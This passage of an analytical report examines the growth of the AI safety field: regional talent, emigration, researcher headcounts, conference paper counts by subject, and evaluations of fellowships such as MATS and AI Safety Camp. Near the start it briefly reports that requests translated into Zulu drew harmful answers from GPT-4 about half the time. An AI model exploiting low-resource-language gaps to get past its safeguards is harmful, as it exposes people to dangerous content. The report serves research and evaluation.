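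The two agendas overlap most clearly in language. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated dangerous requests into Zulu and put them to GPT-4, which gave harmful answers about half the time, compared with less than 1% of the time in English. Developers have since replaced GPT-4, but the experiment showed that safety tests in English can miss a serious weakness. The Hub plans to build risk-detection tools in several African languages, according to the UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*. Researchers who speak Zulu have an advantage in this work over most people at the large AI companies, and their findings matter to anyone worried about misuse. ILINA has also moved towards local evidence. Its *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* invites projects that use data on AI's effects in African countries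 to advise those countries' governments.

### Emigration and remote work

The evidence on emigration among AI safety researchers is mostly anecdotal. Gelves wrote that Colombia's top technical talent in AI safety "is scarce and mostly lives abroad", and a Colombian researcher at OpenAI gave the closing talk at his event by video. Abungu runs ILINA while studying for a doctorate at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu*. Researchers abroad can still help their home regions, much as expatriates helped to start the Indaba, but they can rarely supervise a student at a local university or create a post there.

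Research on other sciences suggests why people leave. Shulamit Kahn and Megan MacGarvie studied foreign scientists with American doctorates, some of whom had visas that required them to return home. Those who worked in poor countries produced much less research than similar scientists in the United States, while in rich countries the difference was small. This difference may be smaller in AI safety, which often needs less equipment. But a programme that persuades people to stay without offering them colleagues, computing and a salary may lose the research they would have done abroad.

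Whether emigration counts as a failure depends on the programme's goals. The Buenos Aires hub aims to place people in useful jobs "locally or abroad", and the posts it lists as linked to its community range from a professorship at the local university to a postdoctoral position at Oxford. The African Hub wants African researchers to lead, so a graduate who moves to California is a loss for it even if she does excellent work there.

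Remote programmes give researchers one less reason to emigrate. SPAR, which offered more than 130 part-time projects in spring 2026, lets a student in Buenos Aires work with a mentor abroad without a visa or a break in her degree. Four of the hub's members have joined it. But the references and contacts she gains could also help her emigrate later. No published study seems to have compared where alumni of remote and residential fellowships live, so it is still a guess that remote programmes reduce emigration. Organisers could test this cheaply by recording each participant's country and employer before the programme and several years later.

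## How large the field has become and what it publishes

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers, so estimates of the field's size come from adding up the staff of known organisations or from counting papers. The two methods give different results. Between 2022 and 2025, the estimated number of technical researchers doubled, while the number of safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences rose more than fifteenfold.

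### The headcount

The most detailed public headcount dates from September 2025 and updates a 2022 count by the same person. It separates technical research from non-technical work (policy, governance and advocacy).

| | FTE in 2022 | FTE in 2025 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The compiler used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then guessed how many people worked full-time on AI safety at each from its website, LinkedIn page and publications. The technical list has about 70 organisations. The largest are the UK's AI Security Institute (50 full-time equivalents), Anthropic (40), Apart Research (40), the non-profit METR (31), which tests advanced AI models, and Google DeepMind (30).

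Some people at the listed organisations disputed the guesses. A researcher at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley put its technical staff at 18 FTE, compared with 10 on the list. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed posts were relevant to the risks of very advanced AI. Such errors partly cancel out across a long list.

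Academics missing from the list are a bigger problem, because each omission lowers the total. The list includes about 15 university groups, mostly ones already known for AI safety, and very few are in China. For example, if a professor spends half her time on attacks against language models and has three students who work on them full-time, her group would add 3.5 FTE to a complete count. This count would include the group only if the compiler had heard of it.

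The growth rates are also uncertain, because the compiler found more organisations the second time. Organisations on the 2025 list that existed in 2022 account for about 400 of the technical posts. If they had all been at their present size in 2022, the field would have grown by only 14% a year. They have presumably hired since then, so the true rate is probably between 14% and 26%. The compiler also fitted a curve to the years since 2010 and got 21%, but assumed that each organisation had its current staff in every year since it was founded. This makes growth look slower than it was. DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010.

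The 71% figure for non-technical work is the least reliable. Organisations that existed by 2022 account for nearly 300 of the 500 posts, three times the earlier estimate for the whole category. Either these organisations tripled in size or the earlier estimate missed many of them.

No comparable headcount for 2026 seems to have appeared. A rough estimate from March covers only AI companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) concluded that their safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. Reported figures for individual companies range from two or three at xAI to about 200 at OpenAI. The 2025 headcount listed only 25 at OpenAI, including governance staff. Much of that gap probably comes from different definitions, since a company may count people who deal with abuse of its products as safety staff.

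In the stock-and-flow model described earlier, a field of S researchers that loses a share a each year needs this many entrants to grow at a rate g:

E = S × (g + a)

The field has 600 researchers. To grow by 26% a year while losing an assumed 10%, it needs 216 entrants in the first year (600 × 0.36), 272 in the second and 343 in the third. At 14% growth, it would need only 144 in the first year. MATS alone could admit up to 360 fellows a year, so training places may no longer limit growth.

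### Safety papers at three conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, where reviewers reject most of the papers submitted. The three most prominent are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). In 2026 a team with a grant from BlueDot Impact, the course provider, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers that these conferences had accepted since 2019. The model labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety papers.

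| Year | Papers on safety | Safety share | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 8.3% | 11,979 |

From 2022 to 2025, the number of safety papers grew about 2.5-fold a year, because conferences accepted 35% more papers each year and safety's share of those papers grew by 85% a year (1.35 × 1.85 ≈ 2.5).

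The 2026 figure does not include NeurIPS, so the table understates the latest growth. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) collected 7,033 papers from the 2025 ICLR and ICML conferences. If the table's 6.1% safety share for 2025 held at each conference, about 430 of those papers were on safety, and the two conferences published more than twice as many in 2026. Silva's classification of papers from ten conferences gave a similar safety share for 2025, 6.4%.

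### How the classifier works and where it can fail

The language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each paper's title and abstract and classified the paper as AI safety, reliability (including truthfulness and explainability), ethics and fairness, or general AI research. The team limited AI safety to misalignment and the risks of the most advanced systems. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects and scored how central safety was to the paper.

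Keyword searches would have been cheaper but less accurate. "Alignment" can mean lining up two medical images or it can concern an AI system's aims, and a language model can usually distinguish the two. It is less accurate on papers near the boundary between classes. A method that stops a chatbot from inventing facts could be classed as safety or reliability research, and an abstract may mention safety in its last sentence only because the subject is popular.

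A steady rate of false positives cannot explain the growth. In 2019 the model labelled 9 of 2,701 papers as safety papers, so even if all nine were mistakes, it wrongly labelled only 0.3% of that year's papers. At the same rate, about 40 of the 744 in 2025 would be mistakes. Steady errors would make the growth look smaller, because they inflate a small share proportionally more than a large one. If the model finds 90% of real safety papers and wrongly labels 0.3% of the others, a sixfold rise from 1% to 6% would appear as a less than fivefold rise from 1.2% to 5.7%.

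An error rate that rose over time would be more serious. Far more papers now deal with language models, and they use words such as "harmful" and "alignment" for many purposes. A model that mislabelled 0.3% of papers in 2019 could easily mislabel a larger share in 2025.

Silva tested a similar classifier by having a different language model, Gemma 4, repeat the work on samples. The comparison uses Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

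κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The two models agreed on 98% of decisions about whether a paper concerned safety or ethics at all (κ = 0.89). They agreed on 85% of decisions about whether safety or ethics was one of the paper's main goals, but chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement, so κ was only 0.46. One of the researchers reviewed 131 labels on which the models differed and agreed with the original model on 96 of them (73%).

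Language models can therefore distinguish safety research from unrelated research quite reliably, but they are less reliable at distinguishing it from research that only mentions safety. The similarity between the 6.1% and Silva's 6.4% is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both studies used DeepSeek models that read only titles and abstracts, so they probably made some of the same mistakes.

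### What the papers study

Interpretability and alignment training together make up nearly half of the 2,328 papers.

| Subject | Typical question | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a model? | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | How can training make a model behave as intended? | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | How can a system withstand hostile inputs? | 298 | 13% |
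| Red-teaming | How can an attacker make a model misbehave? | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | How can developers block harmful requests and answers? | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | How can people supervise work they cannot easily check? | 164 | 7% |
| Eleven other subjects | | 267 | 11% |

Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Only 34 papers are on scheming and deception by AI systems, 9 are on control and 3 are on biological risks.

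These numbers are small partly because the study leaves out workshop papers, preprints (papers posted online before or without peer review), reports and blog posts. Staff at non-profits and AI companies publish much of their work in these forms, since they can share results within days and do not need conference papers to get promoted. The count of nine conference papers on control therefore does not show that only a handful of people study it. The study is a better measure of how far AI safety has entered mainstream machine learning than of the field's total output.

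### The organisations and funders behind the papers

The team also searched the full texts for a list of AI safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment of support or a passing mention. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers had a confirmed connection to at least one of these groups.

Most of the recent safety papers are not linked to any organisation or funder that the team tracked. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers were. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could obtain were, or 16%. The team estimated that it missed about 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the share only to about 17%. Its list may also lack some newer organisations, but there would have to be many of them to change the result.

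The model labelled each connected paper with the organisation that appeared to have led the work. MATS came first with 48 papers over all years, followed by Mila, the Montréal institute, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. But the rules favoured MATS and Mila, because a fellowship programme such as MATS counted as the leader even if it appeared only in the acknowledgments, and Mila got credit for some papers that its members had co-written or mentored but not led. A company counted only if its staff led the work. When every affiliation is counted, Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

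Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 papers, about 5% of all the safety papers. The next charitable funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals and small projects, is credited in 10, and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Open Philanthropy's decisions therefore dominate the philanthropic funding visible in these papers, but most of the safety research at these conferences did not visibly depend on Open Philanthropy.

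### Why papers multiplied faster than staff

The data on organisations suggest that the headcount and the paper count cover mostly different people. In 2026, 804 papers had no connection to a tracked organisation or funder. If each took one person-year, which is only a guess, they required more labour than the whole technical headcount could supply. It is less plausible that the staff in the headcount wrote all the papers, because that would mean output per FTE rose nearly eightfold, from 0.16 papers in 2022 to 1.24 in 2025.

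Author lists also show that many people who publish on AI safety are evidently researchers from other subjects or students who have only just started. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, gathered safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, using a broader definition of safety. They found 9,634 people who had written only on safety, about 16 for every technical FTE in the headcount. Only 1,233 of them (13%) had two or more papers in the sample. The method exaggerates the share of one-time authors, because someone who writes several papers is more likely to touch on ethics and drop out of the group. But even among all safety and ethics authors, only 22% had more than one paper.

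This cannot be the whole explanation, since the number of papers with a tracked organisation or funder also grew faster than the headcount. It rose from 5 in 2019 to 150 in 2026, about 63% a year, though that rate is very rough because it starts from only five papers.

Output per AI researcher has fallen by 9.5% if credit for each paper is split equally among its authors. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026), which examined productivity in computer science and several other fields, found that AI authors now appear on 69.5% more papers a year than at the start of the period it covers, but the average team has grown by 87.2% (1.695 ÷ 1.872 = 0.905). Safety researchers could be an exception, but the general trend gives no reason to expect one.

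New subjects explain little of the growth. Tests for dangerous capabilities, the monitoring of AI systems, and scheming and deception hardly appeared at these conferences before 2023. Together they make up 142 papers, or 6% of the total, so removing them would barely change the trend. Older subjects may still have come to include more kinds of work. A study of how a language model stores facts might have been classed as ordinary machine learning in 2020 and as interpretability, and hence safety, in 2025.

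Relabelling is the hardest explanation to test with titles and abstracts. But many authors must have come from existing research, because safety papers rose from 101 in 2023 to 370 in 2024, and no doctoral programme can train that many new researchers in a year. People who appear to be newcomers often have experience too. *Behind the Paper Explosion* examined people who first posted a computer-science preprint in 2024 and had posted none in other fields. Of those it could trace, over two-fifths already had formal publications.

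Some of these researchers presumably took up new questions once powerful language models became available, and others relabelled work they were already doing. The conference study's list of papers is public, so someone could try to tell the two groups apart by comparing each author's safety papers with their earlier ones, as Myers did in biomedicine.

### Output by country

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, counts research articles by country. Its *Research Almanac*, last updated in August 2026, covers English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. The last column in the table below refers to the 10% of articles with the most citations in each year.

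| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of most-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 4% |

The ETO figures imply a total of about 55,000 articles, nearly a hundred times the 585 safety papers that the conference study found for the same six years. ETO covers many more journals and conferences and uses a much wider definition. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which describes the previous edition, staff tried to include everything commonly linked to AI safety and security, and their classifier sometimes produces false positives. ETO says they had to write the definition themselves because no authoritative journal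 or standard category existed. Even by this broad measure, safety made up only about 2% of AI research between 2018 and 2023.

The United States produces more articles than China, but about 14% of each country's articles are among the most cited. Singapore is not among the ten countries that produce the most articles, yet it has 165 of the most-cited articles, more than India. No African or Latin American country is in the top ten either.

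The American share was 30% in the previous edition and is 21% in the new one, but the two figures are not comparable. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains that the new edition uses different data on authors' affiliations. Many articles may also lack a listed country, since the ten leading countries together account for at most 58% of the total, and less if some articles have authors from more than one of them.

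ETO counts an article towards a country if at least one author is at an institution there, according to its *Documentation*. A paper with nine authors in Beijing and one in Toronto therefore adds as much to Canada's total as to China's. ETO excludes articles without an English title or abstract, which affects China most. China's 12% thus measures its participation in English-language research, and its share of all AI safety research could be considerably higher.

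## How much of the growth the programmes caused

Training programmes expanded as the number of AI safety researchers grew, but public interest in AI was rising too, and some alumni would have joined the field without any programme. A programme's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so evaluators have to estimate it. Most have started by asking what alumni do now.

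### What alumni do now

When MATS surveyed former fellows in 2024, 72 (46%) replied, and 78% of these were working on AI alignment. MATS later advertised that 80% of those who finished before 2025 worked on AI safety or security. When recruiting for summer 2026, it again gave a figure of about 80%, and counted 446 fellows over four years. The later figures cover a wider category than the first because they include security.

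The 2024 response rate implies that MATS asked about 157 people. About 56 of the 72 who replied worked on alignment. The true share was therefore between 36%, if none of the other 85 did, and 90%, if all of them did.

As with Condor Camp's surveys, people who had left the field were probably less likely to reply, so the true share was probably below 78%. Suppose that 60% of alumni work on alignment and 60% of these people reply, compared with 25% of the others. The overall response rate would be 46%, and 78% of the replies would come from people in the field (0.36 ÷ 0.46), as in the survey.

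Self-reporting can raise the figure further, because alumni decide for themselves whether their work counts as alignment. An engineer who makes a company's chatbot more reliable could honestly answer yes or no, and people who spent months training for a career in safety may prefer to answer yes.

According to the anonymous website that analyses MATS's admissions, MATS received 123 replies to a more recent alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025. If MATS asked all of its roughly 450 alumni, about 27% responded. The website's author warned that successful alumni were more likely to take part and suggested treating the results as an upper bound on the programme's effect. The author also wrote that alumni credited contacts and a stronger CV more often than new skills, but in the accompanying counts, skills had the most mentions, with 32 to 30 for CVs and 24 for contacts. The survey is therefore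 weak evidence even of what alumni believe they gained.

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* describes a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, where its author, Asya, makes grants for training and recruitment. In the survey, 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, were asked for the four main influences on their careers, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Asya's team funded. University groups were named most often (25%), followed by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (20%). Only six people (2%) named MATS, which was still small.

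Coefficient Giving was evaluating its own grants, and it surveyed few people whom the programmes had failed to persuade. Suppose a university group has 100 members and five of them go into AI safety. All five may name the group as an influence, even if they would all have entered the field without it. The survey does suggest that many people decide to enter the field well before they apply for a fellowship. If so, fellowships may affect how quickly and how well people start their careers more than whether they start them.

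### A dataset of 647 alumni

An independent researcher avoided non-response by looking up people's career profiles. The dataset covers 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, the governance fellowship GovAI and the Cambridge programme ERA. The researcher's estimate of how many still worked in AI safety was close to MATS's own figure, but it came from quick judgments without a formal definition. The dataset also includes only 218 MATS fellows, about half of the total, and people with easily found profiles may have had more successful careers.

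Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. MATS fellows were more likely to have done another fellowship before MATS (15.1%) than after it (6.9%). ERA fellows showed the opposite pattern (9.5% before and 20.2% after), so ERA seems to serve partly as preparation for other fellowships. A second fellowship isn't necessarily wasteful, since some people need six months of training instead of three.

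Repeat participation makes it easy to count the same success twice. If every programme claimed all its participants, the total would be at least 786 people, but the dataset contains only 647. MATS, for example, lists Apollo Research among the start-ups its alumni co-founded, while the organisers of AI Safety Camp, as quoted in Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (2024), count two of Apollo's founders and four of its jobs among their alumni's achievements. One founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had already studied machine learning to prepare for safety work, and had a grant for safety research, before he joined MATS in early 2023. Asya reports that he started Apollo after deciding at MATS that nobody was testing AI models for deception. MATS may well have influenced what he founded, but he was already in the field.

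The dataset's compiler also estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. Some may have been useful to safety there, while others may have helped make AI more capable. A programme that moved people into such jobs could do harm that its retention figure would not show. But some of the 30 would have worked for these companies anyway, so the 4.5%, like the 80%, does not measure the programmes' effect.

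### From retention to cost

Selection effects are particularly strong in programmes that reject most of their applicants, as MATS does. A programme that chose the applicants most likely to succeed and taught them nothing would still report high retention.

A simple formula turns the retention rate into an estimate of cost:

Cost per additional researcher = C / [N(p₁ − p₀)]

C is the programme's total cost and N is the number of participants. The share of participants who later work in the field is p₁, and the share who would have done so without the programme is p₀. For example, a hypothetical programme spends $7.2 million on 120 fellows, 80% of whom later work in the field.

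| Share who would have entered anyway (p₀) | Additional researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96 | $75,000 |
| 50% | 36 | $200,000 |
| 70% | 12 | $600,000 |
| 78% | 2.4 | $3 million |

Retention is the same in every row, but the cost per added researcher varies fortyfold. Errors in p₁ matter just as much. If the true p₁ were 60% and non-response had inflated the estimate to 80%, a programme with a p₀ of 50% would have added 12 researchers at $600,000 each, instead of 36.

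The same calculation gives a rough idea of how much one programme could have contributed to the field's growth. The number of technical and non-technical staff rose by about 700 between 2022 and 2025. If 80% of MATS's 446 fellows work in the field, that is about 357 people, or half of the increase. But if 50% of the fellows would have entered the field anyway, MATS added about 134 people, or 19% of the increase. If p₀ is 70%, MATS added about 45, or 6%. No one knows the real p₀, and the headcount is uncertain, so these percentages illustrate the range and are not estimates of MATS's effect.

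The formula also omits effects on other people. If an alumnus gets a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken, the programme has changed who works in the field but not how many people do. C normally excludes the research that mentors give up to supervise fellows.

### What a new researcher from AI Safety Camp costs

AI Safety Camp commissioned Arb Research, a consultancy, to estimate how many researchers the camp had produced. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin looked at the publications of 101 people from three online camps. They found 21 who had published nothing on AI before the camp and had published something afterwards, not counting the camp project or its continuation. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields left eight who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

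They also surveyed alumni and received 24 replies. Four respondents believed the camp had been pivotal, and another eight said it had encouraged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was pivotal for none of the alumni who did not reply, those four would be 1.6% of the 249 alumni.

Holton thought that 5–10% of participants became researchers because of the camp. Using budgets of $60,000 and $300,000 for a camp of 100 people, he estimated a cost of $6,000 to $60,000 per new researcher, with middle estimates of $12,000 and $30,000. Applying each of the study's measures directly to the two budgets gives an even wider range.

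| Measure of conversion | Share | Cost per researcher, $60,000 camp | Cost per researcher, $300,000 camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI publication after the camp | 21 of 101 (20.8%) | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| The same, without earlier research experience | 8 of 101 (7.9%) | $7,600 | $37,900 |
| Camp was pivotal, respondents only | 4 of 24 (16.7%) | $3,600 | $18,000 |
| Camp was pivotal, all non-respondents counted as no | 4 of 249 (1.6%) | $37,400 | $187,000 |

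Holton preferred the 7.9% figure, which comes from published work rather than alumni's opinions. But a sample of 101 is compatible with a true rate between about 3.5% and 15%. More importantly, the estimate had no comparison group. Holton and Yagudin assumed that the eight would not have entered the field without the camp, yet all had been interested enough in AI safety to apply. The measure could also miss people who took jobs where they did not publish.

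Arb Research disclosed that its two directors were alumni of the camp and that it had let the camp's organisers comment on a draft. One director, Gavin Leech, was among the respondents who called the camp pivotal. Excluding him would lower the share to 3 of 23, or 13%.

Holton compared the camp's cost with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid about $53,000 a year to people learning to do safety research. The camp looks cheap by comparison, but it usually comes earlier in a career and is only part of the cost of training a researcher. One participant wrote that he went from the camp to two MATS programmes and then to independent research on a grant. The full cost of his training would include all of these.

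### Earlier careers as well as additional ones

A MATS organiser who replied to the study argued that conversion was the wrong measure for his programme, because MATS mainly tries to accelerate people who already want to do safety research. He thought that without MATS they would apply for grants, move to a city with other researchers and hope that a mentor answered their emails. Similarly, one of the colleagues Asya quotes would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but thought that a grant and the GovAI fellowship had made them useful much sooner.

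Researcher-years can measure both effects:

Additional researcher-years = N[(p₁ − p₀)L + p₀d]

L is the length of a career in the field, and d is the time a programme saves someone who would have entered anyway. In the invented programme of 120 fellows, suppose p₁ is 80%, p₀ is 70%, careers last ten years and the programme saves one year. The 12 additional researchers contribute 120 years, and the 84 who start earlier contribute another 84. Counting those earlier starts lowers the cost per researcher-year from $60,000 to about $35,000. MATS's defence is therefore reasonable, but d is as hard to observe as p₀, because alumni can only guess how long they would have taken to find a post without the programme.

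### The Center for AI Safety's model

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, tried to include such differences in a single model. It measures results in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a full year's work today by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning, at peak productivity, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. The model adds up each participant's expected contribution over 60 years:

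Research years per participant = e × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) y(t) d(t) s(t) dt

Here e converts different jobs into the equivalent of a research scientist, and a is ability. The functions inside the integral are hours worked (h), the relevance of the research (r), productivity (y), the discount for later work (d) and the probability of staying in AI (s). The modellers calculate the total with and without the programme and take the difference.

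In the simplest case, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of working as a research scientist for 58 years. That gives 1.16 expected years of research per person, or 11.6 in total, at about $17,000 per year of research. This assumes that none of the students' research would have been relevant to safety without the programme. If half of it would have been relevant anyway, the cost of each additional year of safety research would double.

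The full model gave very different results for different programmes.

| Programme | Budget | Research years added | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | $209,000 |
| Machine-learning safety course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | $52,000 |
| Student group at a leading university | $350,000 | 50 | $7,000 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | $2,900 |
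| Safety workshop at the NeurIPS conference | $110,000 | 360 | $310 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | $35 |

The estimate that a conference party produces a year of research for $35 is hard to believe. The modellers assumed that the party led some established scientists to work on more relevant subjects, and even a small effect on many productive people would add up to a lot of research. But no one seems to have checked whether the guests changed what they worked on. The Center ran the undergraduate course itself and still ranked it second from the bottom of this table, so the model isn't simply biased towards its sponsor.

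Several of the assumptions could change the results greatly. The modellers counted a professor as ten research scientists, and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of a research scientist. They valued research 20% less for each year of delay, so a year of research now is worth the same as six years of research eight years from now. If research instead becomes 20% more valuable each year, because researchers will have better models to study, a year now is worth about a quarter of a year then. The relevance weights matter even more, since switching between two plausible views of which subjects are relevant can change a result a thousandfold. The modellers set most of these numbers after only brief thought, and the Center called the analysis a starting point for discussion.

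Holton's estimate for AI Safety Camp proved sensitive to his assumptions when he converted it into the same unit. He started with ten years of research per new researcher at a cost of $30,000, or 333 years per $1 million. Applying the 20% discount and assuming that only half of the recruits became scientists cut this to about 75 years. He added that a three-year delay before people entered the field would halve it again.

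### Comparing people on either side of the line

Researchers in other fields have estimated p₀ more directly, by following applicants who narrowly missed a grant. If a funder ranks applicants and can pay for 50 of them, the 50th and 51st are probably almost equally good, so any large difference in their later careers is more likely to come from the grant than from their ability. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, estimates the effect only for applicants near the cutoff, who may benefit more or less than the best applicants.

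In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch grant of €250,000 for recent doctoral graduates. They compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

| Later outcome | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
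| Became a full professor | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more from other major grants, more than twice as much as the narrow losers. The first grant seems to have helped their careers, but it did not measurably increase their publications or citations. The earlier award may have impressed reviewers, or the winners may have had more time to write a good second proposal.

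Some of the gap arose because narrow losers were less likely to apply for a mid-career grant. Among those who applied, 44% of the narrow winners succeeded (26 ÷ 59), compared with 25% of the narrow losers (10 ÷ 40). If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% would have won a grant instead of 10%, closing nearly a third of the gap. Bol and colleagues found that departures from academia or from the country did not explain why losers applied less.

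Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, studied all applications from 1980 to 2000 for a much larger grant, the standard research award of the US National Institutes of Health. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over five years, an increase of 7%. They thought this was because many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. The comparison therefore measures the effect of this grant compared with the next best source of funds, which may be much smaller than the effect of having funds at all.

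The UK's Medical Research Council did not have to choose by score alone, so Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, used a different method. They compared 408 winners of early-career awards with 406 applicants who lost at the last stage, weighting the two groups to match in age, earlier funding, citations and other recorded characteristics. The weighting can't correct for qualities that the reviewers noticed but nobody recorded.

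The winners again received more funding later, but overall they did not publish more or receive more citations. Women who won gained citations compared with women who lost, while men did not. For yearly citations, however, the published margins of error are wide enough that this difference between women and men could be chance. Stavropoulou and Viney left out 45 losers who had won a similar award from another funder. This probably makes the gap in later funding look larger, since it removes some of the most successful losers. It also makes the publication result more convincing, because the winners did not publish more even than a weakened comparison group.

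All of these studies concern scientists who were already trained, so they provide little evidence about whether a fellowship can teach a newcomer to do research. They do show that a selective award can easily improve someone's career without a visible change in their output, which gives evaluators a reason to record publications and jobs separately.

### Why the method is hard to use with 120 places

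Each MATS stream ranks its own applicants, so the programme has dozens of short rankings instead of a single admission cutoff. An evaluator could compare the last person each stream admitted with the first it rejected, then pool the results. But a rejected applicant may get a place in another stream, apply again for the next cohort or join a different fellowship. As with the American grants, the comparison would then measure the benefit of MATS over the alternatives.

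A lottery would make the comparison cleaner. Staff would admit the applicants they clearly preferred, reject those they clearly did not want, and draw lots for the remaining places among people they could hardly tell apart. They would then follow everyone in the draw. Since chance alone would decide who won a place, the winners and losers would be alike on average, even in ways their applications did not show.

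The number of people it takes depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Suppose 80% of the people admitted to a programme go on to work in AI safety. A randomised trial would need 36 people in each group to detect the programme's effect if 50% of those turned away did the same, and 290 if 70% did. If MATS filled 30 of its 120 places in each cohort by lottery among 60 people, two cohorts would be enough to detect the larger effect. The smaller one would take ten cohorts, or more than three years, plus the time it takes to see where people end up. By then the programme and the job market might have changed considerably.

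Even a perfect lottery could give a misleading estimate if rejection discourages people, as it seems to have done in the Netherlands. The losers would then do worse than if the programme had never existed, and comparing them with the winners would count that harm as a benefit of the programme. If a programme rejects about 2,000 people at a time and rejection leads 1% of them to give up on AI safety, the field loses about 20 people, more than the 12 that the invented programme adds when p₀ is 70%.

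MATS could already use its waiting list, which apparently had 63 people in summer 2026, to estimate how much difference a place makes. Whether someone on the list gets in depends partly on whether a higher-ranked applicant turns down a place, which has little to do with the person waiting. In 2028, MATS could look up everyone on the list and compare those who got in with those who did not, allowing for their rank. It could use public profiles to avoid relying on replies from people it had rejected. With about 30 people in each group at best, MATS could detect only a very large effect, but it could add later waiting lists at almost no cost.

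## Whether trained researchers find supervisors and posts

A fellowship adds to research capacity only if its graduates find work in the field. Many AI safety research fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, yet a spring 2026 estimate was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish one that year. The September 2025 headcount included only 600 technical researchers in the whole field.

The analyst gave no calculation for the total of 2,000 and took the acceptance rates from their own unpublished research. MATS could admit up to 360 fellows a year, and Anthropic has had more than 200 since early 2025, or around 120 a year. Many other full-time programmes are much smaller, so the total probably includes part-time and remote programmes such as SPAR.

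Some people also appear in the total more than once. In the dataset of nine fellowships, 647 people held at least 786 places. At that rate, 2,000 to 2,500 completed fellowships would represent about 1,650 to 2,060 people. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* lists Jazon Szabo, who already had a doctorate in AI alignment from King's College London and had completed two technical fellowships, one of them at MATS.

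If half of these people go back to a degree or want policy or other non-technical work, roughly 825 to 1,030 would be looking for a technical post. The faster growth rate from the headcount implied 216 openings in the first year, or one for every four or five job seekers. But the headcount was incomplete, and with three times as many openings there would be fewer than two people for each. Competition for posts is therefore likely, but how severe it is depends on numbers nobody has measured well.

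80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) reports that AI listings on its job board rose throughout 2023, levelled off in 2024 and reached a record in January 2025. The board carried 3,654 AI safety and security listings in the three years to March 2026, about 1,200 a year. These include jobs in operations, policy and information security, so only some would suit a newly trained researcher.

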